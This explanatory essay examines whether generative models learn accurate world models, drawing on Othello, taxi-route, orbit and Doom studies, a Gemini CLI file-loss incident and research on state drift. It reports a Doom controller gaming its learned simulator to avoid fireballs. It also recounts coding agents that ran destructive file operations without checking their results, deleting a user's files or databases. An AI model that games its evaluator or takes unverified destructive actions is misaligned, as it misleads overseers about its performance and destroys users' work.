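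Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the board state. Editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it probably computes them in more than one way. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites an analysis that goes further and describes Othello-GPT's world model as fragmented.

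### How to tell two junctions apart

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that counting legal next moves is a weak test, because different situations often allow the same next move. Take a town with four junctions and three two-way streets:

| Junction | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| A, north-west | east to B |
| B, north-east | west to A, south to D |
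| C, south-west | east to D |
| D, south-east | west to C, north to B |

The only legal turn at A or C is east, so a model that confuses the two still gets the next turn right. The mistake appears one turn later. "East, south" is a legal route from A, but going east from C leads to D, which has no street going south.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, applies to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two states really are different, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, but that sequence may be long. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

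They derived two tests from the theorem:

- **Compression** takes two routes to the same junction. "From A, east" and "from D, north" both end at B, so the model should accept the same continuations after each.
- **Distinction** takes routes to two different junctions, such as A and C. The model should accept "east, south" at A and reject it at C. Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model treats as distinguishing. Precision is the share of those it treats as distinguishing that really are.

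A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1 per cent. To test compression, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the model accepted them after the other. A single disagreement counted as a failure. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticises the reliance on a sensitive threshold and proposes checking models with adversarial sequences, chosen to expose errors. Vafa and colleagues did try other thresholds and rules for accepting a turn.

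### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. New York's taxi records included the start and end of each ride but not the route, so the team generated three sets of routes. The first used shortest paths, the second used shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third used random walks. Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination and the compass direction of every turn.

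The transformers learned to navigate well. For pairs of places that it had not seen together, the model trained on shortest paths produced the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. The two new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
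| Shortest paths with noise | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures in the first column are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model distinguished between junctions almost perfectly but failed compression half the time. It scored 100 per cent on compression when the researchers checked only the next turn, so its failures came later in the route.

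The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. They kept the real junctions and followed each route turn by turn. Where the model took a street that did not exist, they added one, choosing the street that let the route continue furthest. The reconstructed map had streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model did not just have a good map and make occasional mistakes.

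They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with randomly chosen legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the proportion of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with noise | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
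| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The size of the shortest-path training set implies an average of about 38 turns per route. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of such routes would contain a detour. About a third of the routes failed, so one detour was apparently enough to make the model fail in most cases. The random-walk model had trouble only when detours were very frequent. Its success rate fell to 0.51 when the chance of a detour was 75 per cent per turn and each detour was the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

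Two versions of Othello-GPT showed the same contrast. The version trained on random moves scored at least 0.98 on every test and still produced valid games when moves were forced on it. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and only 66 per cent of its games stayed valid when 1 per cent of its moves were replaced with random legal ones.

### Accurate orbits and a false law of gravity

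In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) whether a transformer trained on orbits would likewise get from the orbits to the force. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

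Their new test, the inductive-bias probe, examines how a model learns something new. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in limited data in one way instead of another. In the four-junction town, the test would work like this:

1. Give each junction a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Train the model further on a few routes, each marked with the label of the junction where it ends.
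3. Ask for the labels of other routes.
4. Repeat with many random labellings.

A model that had learned the map would give any two routes to B the same label in every repeat, and would give routes to A and C different labels in some repeats. One score measures whether the model respects states, as in the first case, and the other whether it distinguishes them, as in the second. A perfect score on either is 1.

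On Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves gave the trained model no advantage in learning new facts about boards. The trained models tended to treat boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves, as in the earlier confusion between A and C. Among the models tested, those with better scores also learned new tasks better, such as judging which player had more discs.

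For orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers trained the model on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of that state. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They next trained it to output the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

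where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the model's answers. Over five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, and three of them left out the distance altogether. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true state.

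These formulas show that the model's answers did not follow Newton's law and varied from sample to sample. They may not be the model's own theory of gravity, because a search for formulas will return something even when the answers follow no simple law.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the orbit model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector of random numbers, so neighbouring bins started out as unrelated as distant ones. Training only partly fixed this. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained vectors, they got an R² of only 0.86. Gravity depends on distance, which a model cannot calculate accurately from imprecise positions.

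They trained new transformers on exact coordinates instead, adding noise to the past positions so that the models learned to recover from small errors. These models predicted orbits well, but what they represented depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the dimensions less well.

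Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A model given only two positions needs something like that last term, but a model given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and extend it. The ellipse models also predicted more accurately, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. In this experiment, training for the best predictions would have selected Kepler's model over Newton's.

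An ellipse correctly describes the orbit of one planet around one sun, but it would be wrong if a second star passed close by. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model based on forces would handle such unfamiliar cases. They used a simplified version of the original set-up, and their probes show that the force can be read from the model's internal state but don't show that the model computes with it. Still, their results suggest that a test for Newton's law can miss a different world model that suits the training task.

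### Looking inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model and found an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of the junctions, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activations at least nine times in ten. In 200 test cases, they replaced the current junction in the activations with another near the destination. The model then chose the right turn for the new junction 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent after similar edits using random junctions. The map also included the streets, as a probe could identify the next junction from a junction and a turn 89 per cent of the time.

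Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position on it. In the terms used for the warehouse robot, they found mainly an error in the state, whereas Vafa and colleagues had inferred an error in the dynamics. The Royal Majesty's officers similarly had a sound chart with the wrong position marked on it.

The model loses track of the taxi's location because it stores thousands of junctions as overlapping patterns in the same activations. Normally the pattern for the true junction is much the strongest. It weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 from its destination, and the pattern for another junction can then become stronger. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test used to draw the map, where destinations were typically 32 turns away instead of 9. Many of the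 resulting errors are harmless because junctions with the same legal turns have similar patterns. The merging that Vafa and colleagues had counted as a defect therefore also limits the harm from these errors.

This explains how a probe can read the taxi's location from a model whose reconstructed map is incoherent. In the map test, the probe identified the taxi's junction correctly about 99 per cent of the time, but a single bad error was enough to cause an illegal turn, and the model made illegal turns on 8.5 per cent of rides. The reconstruction added a false street for each of these turns. The check with random errors did not rule out this explanation, because it spread errors evenly, while the model's errors were concentrated on long, difficult rides.

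The compression test has a similar weakness. In all 146 pairs of routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared junction after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The disagreements arose in the continuations. When they lengthened the continuations by moving the destinations further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the starting junctions were still almost always correct.

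However, losing track of its position does not explain all of the model's failures. When the researchers strengthened the correct position after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, but compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. The finding that detours can make the model fail also holds, whatever the cause.

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
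|---|---|---|
| Legal next moves | whether the next prediction obeys the rules | confusion between states with the same legal moves |
| Probe | whether an outsider can read the state | whether the model uses it |
| Editing activations | whether the stored state affects the moves | whether the model finds the right state in unfamiliar cases |
| Compression and distinction | whether long continuations fit the true state | which part of the model failed |
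| Inductive-bias probe | whether the model applies the state to new tasks | a state that it uses only for its original task |

### Training data, size and method

Beckmann and colleagues' defence covers only the random-walk model. They could reliably identify just 12.7 per cent of the junctions in the model trained on shortest paths, and 17.1 per cent in the one trained on noisy shortest paths. Vafa and colleagues' probe had found the location more than 90 per cent of the time in both, but it used a different method and averaged over all positions. The original conclusion that these two models never learned the map still looks right.

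Random walks visit junctions from many directions and include the wrong turns that an efficient driver avoids. The random-walk model also had about 40 times as much training text as the shortest-path model, so variety is not the only possible explanation for its success. But the model trained on noisy shortest paths had 14 times as much text as the one trained on plain shortest paths and did no better at compression or at handling detours, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity.

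Beckmann and colleagues compared the original random-walk model with one that had the same number of layers but was about a quarter as wide. The narrower model completed 77.5 per cent of routes with frequent forced detours, against 63.1 per cent for the wider one. Its map was no better, but it lost track of its location a third as often.

A change in the training method helped slightly more. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer has access to its whole history, so ordinary training does not force it to condense that history into a belief state. They add a second training task, in which the model predicts its own next internal state from the current one and the next item. They prove that a model that did both tasks perfectly would have a belief state. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, the method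 raised the narrower model's success with detours to 78.5 per cent and made its streets easier to read.

There is less evidence on large language models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven models trained on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, all learned the layout of the board. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it judged further clues consistently in only 21 per cent of cases. The best model on this test, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, reached 53 per cent. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

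*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) concludes from the taxi and orbit studies that high predictive accuracy on familiar inputs does not guarantee that the underlying model is correct. The three taxi models support this claim well. They predicted next turns almost equally well, but with detours at one turn in ten, two of them failed on nearly every route and the third on almost none. The claim can be tested elsewhere, and it would be much weaker if, across many systems, the models that did best on familiar inputs also did best on unfamiliar ones. It matters most for an agent that plans with a learned model, because its plans can take it into situations its training data didn't cover.

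## An agent trained inside its own learned simulation

In their 2018 paper *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained agents to survive in the video game Doom. The agents practised only in a simulation that a neural network had learned from recordings of the game. Some scored almost perfectly in the simulation but did no better than random play in the real game.

### A controller that never sees the game

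In the Doom task, monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of more than 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber built the agent in three parts:

1. The encoder compresses each video frame into 64 numbers.
2. The predictor is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. From the current 64 numbers and the chosen action, it calculates a probability distribution for the next 64 and the chance that the player dies.
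3. The controller chooses an action from a weighted sum of the 64 numbers and the predictor's internal state. It has only 1,088 adjustable weights, while the other two parts have about 6 million between them.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random moves and trained the encoder and then the predictor on them. Next they disconnected the game. The predictor sampled a next frame from its distribution, the controller responded, and the predictor sampled another. An evolutionary algorithm tried many sets of weights for the controller and kept those with which it survived longest in this simulation.

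A setting called temperature controls how randomly the predictor draws each frame. At a low temperature, it almost always draws something close to the most likely frame. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
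| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

The controller with the highest simulated score performed worst of the five in the actual environment. The rank correlation between simulated and actual scores is −0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Five controllers are a very small sample, and each simulated score comes from a different version of the simulation, but a high simulated score here was clearly no reason to expect a high actual one.

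### Monsters that do not shoot

Two different faults produced high scores. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some runs. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that put it out. This trick doesn't work in Doom itself. The controller could find it partly because it received the predictor's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned model's blind spots as new laws of physics for the agent to exploit.

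At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. The predictor represented "a fireball appears" and "no fireball appears" as separate peaks in its distribution, and with so little randomness it never switched to the first. Because there were no fireballs to dodge, the controller did not have to cheat and had nothing to learn.

Neither fault could produce a residual during training, because the simulated frame was itself the predictor's prediction.

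Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back. It also made tricks less reliable, since a move that depends on an exact response fails when the response varies. At 1.30, the simulation was so hard that the controller learned less. Ha and Schmidhuber found that 1.15 was the best setting by testing in the real game, since nothing inside the simulation showed this.

### How small errors grow

A learned simulation can also go wrong without being exploited. In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so a small early error affects every later prediction. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) call this the compounding-error problem in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*.

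Suppose a model predicts where a rolling ball will be and adds an error of up to 1 cm at each step. Let L be the factor by which the ball's motion multiplies an existing gap between two positions in one step. After H steps, the error is at most

1 cm × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

| Surface | L | Largest error after 10 steps | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, where gaps shrink | 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm |
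| Flat table, where gaps stay the same | 1.0 | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| Ridge of a roof, where gaps widen | 1.1 | 16 cm | 11.6 m |

Dead reckoning behaves like the flat table, which is why the Royal Majesty's error grew at a roughly steady rate. One-step errors small enough to be harmless in the bowl can make predictions useless on the ridge. Consistent with this, *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) found in tests on simulated and real machines that high errors were most strongly linked to unstable motion in the system itself. Asadi and colleagues' remedy is a model that predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions at once, so it doesn't build on its own predictions.

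### Does success decay as p to the power n?

Critics of language models often make a similar but simpler argument. If each step is correct with probability p, the probability that all n steps are correct is pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, that is 37 per cent after 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) presents this decay as a property of models that generate text one token at a time. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) traces the argument to Yann LeCun, among others.

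The arithmetic is correct if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. But suppose an agent goes off track at 1 per cent of steps and, once off track, has a 20 per cent chance at each step of noticing and recovering. It will then have about a 95 per cent chance (0.20 / 0.21) of being on track after 100 steps, and the same chance after 1,000.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) adds that a few "key tokens" account for most of the risk of error. This alone does not make a long text more likely to be entirely correct. If 5 tokens in 100 have an error rate of 10 per cent and the rest 0.5 per cent, the chance of getting all 100 right is still 37 per cent. The chance improves for longer texts if they contain proportionally fewer key tokens and their other tokens are almost never wrong.

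Independence can also fail in the other direction, because an error that stays in the context may make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this qualitatively as an error rate that grows by a constant factor at each step, without fitting any values to data. One also cannot assume a 20 per cent recovery rate, since *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) points to growing evidence that models are poor at correcting themselves without outside feedback.

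So pⁿ is a fair estimate when errors are irreversible or go undetected, but it is too pessimistic for an agent that regularly gets evidence of its mistakes and acts on it. Alaswad and colleagues credit world models with this kind of feedback, but it comes from observing the environment, so a world model gets none during a rollout. A language model gets some when it reads a tool's output.

### Searching for the model's mistakes

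Compounding error affects any plan, even a random one. Model exploitation occurs when an optimiser, such as Ha and Schmidhuber's evolutionary algorithm, searches for high predicted scores and finds places where the model is wrong. Exploitation can happen in a single step.

Suppose that 1,000 plans are all really worth 50 points, and a model estimates each with an independent random error of typically 10 points. The highest estimate will average about 82. With ten plans, it would average about 65. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but searching more plans turns up a larger overestimate.

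*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a model ranking one policy above another that is better in the real world. The paper proves that, if an agent can vary its policy freely, any model whose ranking differs from the true one reverses at least one pair of policies. This result is limited, because it rules out only models that differ solely by treating policies as equal when one is better, and the reversals may be tiny.

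The paper's calculation of how far ahead an agent can safely plan is more useful. Let each step earn between 0 and 1 point, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any one step. If a designer can live with reversals worth up to one point in total, the formula reduces to

safe horizon = 1 + 1/√δ

When δ is 1 per cent, the horizon is 11 steps. Extending it about tenfold, to 101 steps, requires reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent. Because δ is the worst error anywhere, a model that is very accurate on average may still have a short safe horizon if some situations were rare in its training data.

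### Short rollouts, ensembles and penalties

The simplest remedy is to start each rollout from a real, recorded state and stop after a few steps. On the ridge, this would limit the error to 16 cm instead of 11.6 m. The agent then needs a separate estimate of what happens after the rollout ends, and that estimate can be wrong too.

A second remedy is to train several models, an ensemble, on the same task and compare their predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats disagreement as a warning that the models may be extrapolating beyond their data. The designer can then subtract a penalty for it. In this invented example, the penalty is the standard deviation of five models' predictions:

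| Plan | Five predictions | Average | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 90, 30, 10 | 66 | 38 | 28 |
| B | 61, 60, 60, 60, 59 | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| C | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The penalty rightly puts B ahead of A. But suppose C goes through a door that somebody locked after the recordings ended, and is really worth 10. All five models learned from the old recordings, so they agree, and the agent chooses C. An ensemble's members disagree because of differences between them, usually in their random starting weights and training samples. Their disagreement can't reveal an error that comes from something they share, such as missing data or a vocabulary with no entry for the relevant thing. The Royal Majesty's receiver and autopilot also agreed because they shared the source of their error.

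Some methods, such as MOReL (2020), apply a harsher penalty. MOReL alters the model so that a highly uncertain step leads to a state the agent can't leave, which steers the optimiser towards familiar territory. This also depends on the model being uncertain where it is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested running the trained agent in the real game, recording what happens and retraining the predictor on the results. That exposes shared errors, but it requires letting a partly trained agent act in the real world.

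### Diamonds from recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself. Its predecessor, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had learned to find diamonds by playing the game. Finding one takes an experienced person about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

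Dreamer 4 used two safeguards against its model's errors. Rollouts began from recorded situations, and training penalised the agent for straying far from the behaviour it had first learned by imitating people. In 1,000 hour-long games of the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time and found a diamond, a longer task with more chances to fail, 0.7 per cent of the time. Practice in the simulation improved on imitation alone in the real game, so the agent had learned more than tricks that work only in the simulation.

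The team tested the simulation separately by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model. Oasis tended to add large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 learned from a wider range of games and real video. Hafner and colleagues could not give it the same test because it accepted only camera movements and a single "interact" button. In 2025, they judged that such models still had trouble with the precise physics of objects.

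### Testing robots on generated video

Developers also use learned simulators to test finished policies, since trials on real robots are slow and expensive. In Quevedo, Liang and Yang's *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), a video model generates what the robot's camera would see after each action, and a second model judges whether the robot succeeded. The generated arm moved much like a real one, but contact with objects remained difficult to simulate realistically, and that contact often decides whether a task succeeds.

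*PlayWorld* (2026), *RoboWorld* (2026), *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *PrimeSim* (2026) have since measured how well simulated success rates agree with those from a reference. They usually report the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of rates lie on a rising straight line. *PrimeSim* also tested a rival video model, Wan2.2.

| Source | Reference | Pearson correlation |
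|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | Real robots, 20 trials per policy | 0.88 |
| *RoboWorld* | Real-robot leaderboard, 8 policies | 0.99 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots, 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |
| *PrimeSim* | Conventional simulator, 8 policies | 0.99 |
| Wan2.2, in *PrimeSim* | Conventional simulator, 8 policies | 0.91 |

These figures are impressive, but important errors can remain despite a high correlation. Wan2.2 underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. The eight policies in that test had success rates from 29 to 85 per cent, and ranking policies that vary so widely is easier than choosing between two good ones. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in simulation than on real robots, even though the trials began from situations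 like those in the training data.

These results probably differ from Doom's −0.7 because the Doom controllers had evolved to score well in the simulation, whereas these tests mostly compared policies that had learned elsewhere. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw. A developer who tests thousands of versions and keeps the top scorer is also optimising for the simulated score, so the agreement measured on eight policies may not hold for that version.

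The survey lists policy testing as one use of GAIA-3, a world model for driving. Another driving system, OmniDreams, generates only what the car's sensors would detect, while a conventional simulator handles traffic and physics. This limits what the learned part can get wrong, but the simulated traffic still behaves only as its programmers expected.

### Language models in place of software

An agent that works with software can practise on a language model that imitates the software. If the agent asks to transfer money, for example, the model writes the bank's reply and updates a record of the accounts.

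*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 such requests in 167 simulated environments. Each model received the full state before the request and the code that would handle the request, and had to predict the reply and the new state. When the request should change nothing, the models got the state right at least 97.5 per cent of the time. They did far worse when several entries had to change. On requests that called for three to six changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 got the reply exactly right in 76.5 per cent of cases but the state exactly right in only 8.5 per cent, so in at least 68 per cent of cases it gave a correct reply and a wrong state.

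In this test, the models answered without extended reasoning, and a single wrong entry counted as failure. Some entries depended on facts such as the current time, which a model may have had no way of knowing. A wrong timestamp may do no harm, but a transfer that credits one account without debiting the other does. An agent that sees only "transfer complete" can't tell that the transfer went wrong, and if the training program calculates its reward from the faulty record, the agent may learn that a wrong action works.

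## A coding agent that moved files into a folder that did not exist

An agent working with real software can also infer more from a reply than the reply supports. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's open-source agent, which runs commands on the user's computer. He asked it to reorganise a folder of coding experiments and lost the files. According to the usual account, the agent's command to create a new folder failed, and the agent then moved the files as though the folder existed.

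Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent found that it could not rename its own working folder, so it proposed creating the new folder next to it and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir`, which creates a folder, followed by:

`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder, and the two dots stand for the folder above it, in this case the desktop. Gupta looked on his desktop and found no new folder. He asked the agent to undo the change. It searched several times, then reported that it had lost his data.

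### Three files and one name

WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) gives Gupta's explanation of the loss. If the destination is an existing folder, `move` puts the file inside it. If nothing with that name exists, `move` treats the destination as the file's new name. Suppose the source folder contains notes.txt, app.py and sales.csv, and `move` handles them one at a time.

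| File moved | Where the agent believes it is | What the disk holds, if Gupta is right |
|---|---|---|
| notes.txt | in the new folder | a file named "anuraag_xyz project" containing the notes |
| app.py | in the new folder | a file of that name containing the program; the notes are gone |
| sales.csv | in the new folder | a file of that name containing the sales figures; the program is gone too |

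Windows reports how many files it has moved and counts a renamed file as moved, so these messages would not have contradicted the agent's belief. Adding a backslash to the end of the destination would have exposed the error, because it marks the destination as a folder. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, a reader who tried this reported getting an error message and "0 file(s) moved".

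Other readers in that discussion doubted that this was how Gupta lost his files. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single name, and another wrote that a move with an asterisk creates the missing folder. A third showed Windows prompting for confirmation before overwriting a file, though it may not do so when a script runs the command. Overwriting would have left one file named "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop, but a reader who examined the commands' output found no such file.

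The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July and attributes the story to Gupta, who posted what he presented as the full log. There is reasonably good evidence that he lost files after the agent ran these commands. It is unknown why `mkdir` failed, though one reader suspected that the agent's restrictions had stopped it from writing outside its working folder.

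Much of the remaining explanation came from language models. In a message quoted on frontpage, the agent guessed that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". It had no record of events beyond the text of the conversation, and a reader pointed out that a model will also explain actions it never took if they appear in a made-up log. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows commands work and had used AI to analyse the failure. The overwriting story usefully illustrates how a missing folder can lead to destroyed files, but it is weak evidence that Gupta's files were destroyed that way.

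Whether or not that explanation is right, the agent's main error was to continue as if the folder existed without looking for it. The asterisk covers files but not subfolders, so the subfolders were still in the old place after the first move. This was a hint, but the agent apparently treated them as unfinished work and tried to move them separately. Listing the desktop's contents at that point would have shown that the folder was missing, though perhaps too late to save the files.

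### A world model made of text

Like most language-model agents, Gemini CLI worked from its context, which contained Gupta's request, the commands, their output and the agent's own remarks. It had no separate map of the disk. After the agent wrote that it was moving the files to the new folder, it read that sentence along with the rest of its context before choosing its next command. STRIPS, Shakey's planner, also assumed that each action had its intended effects.

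A change on the disk does not alter the text already in the agent's context. If Gupta had moved a file to another folder while the agent was working, an earlier listing would still have shown it in the old place. The agent could have learned of the move only by running another command. A new listing would have appeared below the old one without replacing it, and the model would have had to work out which was current.

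A command's output can also be ambiguous. At the standard Windows prompt, `mkdir` prints nothing when it succeeds, so an agent that sees no output has some reason to assume success. But it will also see no output if the software connecting it to the terminal loses an error message. In the discussion on frontpage, one programmer reported seeing coding tools that cut off a command's output or did not tell the model that a command had failed. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, describes the reverse error in *AI sometimes thinks terminal commands didn't succeed when they did*. The agent moves or renames files successfully, concludes that it has failed and tries again, so some commands run twice.

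Programs can check a command's exit status, which is a better signal than printed text. The exit status is a number, and by convention 0 means success. A simple script that stopped at any other number would not have attempted the move, provided that `mkdir` reported its failure correctly.

The agent's context may also contain less of what is on disk than the agent assumes. Another programmer in the discussion described GitHub Copilot garbling a file while editing it. Copilot announced that it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, but its context no longer held enough of the original to do so.

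### Failed actions, outside changes and unused facts

Gupta's agent assumed that a failed action had succeeded. Checking the result as soon as the action finishes is enough to catch this kind of error.

A change the agent didn't make is harder to notice because it may leave no trace in the agent's context. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) separates facts that change through the agent's own actions, such as whether it has completed a step, from facts that can change without them, such as where an object is or whether a door is open. An agent can often work out the first kind by rereading its history, but it has to look again to check the second.

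An agent can also have the correct fact in its context and not use it. One programmer in the Hacker News discussion had asked Claude to work through a to-do list. Claude started on an item that the list already showed as completed, and deleted the existing database files before writing new ones. Another look at the disk would not necessarily help here, since the list already contained the information that should have stopped it. (A model may also notice a contrary fact and explain it away, as some Claude models did in 2026.)

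### How often is the right fact ignored?

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this last error "state drift". The agent has the relevant fact in its context but acts on an old or incomplete version of it. Suppose a project has 1,600 annotators, and a user says it therefore needs 5 external ones. The number of annotators later changes to 1,200. A model may give the new number correctly when asked, but still plan for 5 external annotators.

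To separate this from a failure to find the fact, Fan and colleagues used a version of LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, that puts all the necessary evidence in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Language models from two families then judged the causes, and both labelled 16 of the 36 failures as drift, about 5 per cent of all the questions. Drift was more common when an answer had to combine several conversations (10 of 14 failures) than when a single fact had been updated (2 of 8).

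These labels are uncertain. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement between judges, is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Two passes of judging reached 0.67 on whether a failure was drift, but a judge from another model family reached only 0.37. Agreement on why the wrong value had prevailed was close to zero. The two people who checked the labels found less drift than the models did, so Fan and colleagues treat their rates as upper limits. However, when the two checkers described failures without having seen the categories, their descriptions fitted those categories, so drift seems to be a real category even though its share of failures is uncertain. That share also varies by task. On MemoryArena, another test, the judges attributed 63.5 per cent of the failures in shopping tasks to drift but only 19 per cent in travel planning, where misunderstanding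 was the most common cause.

Because the judges could not agree on causes, the team built StateMemBench, a test that specifies the cause of an error in advance. A program generates a series of events and replays them to calculate the correct answer. It also calculates the answer a system would give if it missed a particular update. A language model turns the events into 234 conversations, and the tested system answers 322 questions about them. A wrong answer that matches the outdated one counts as drift, so no judge has to guess the cause.

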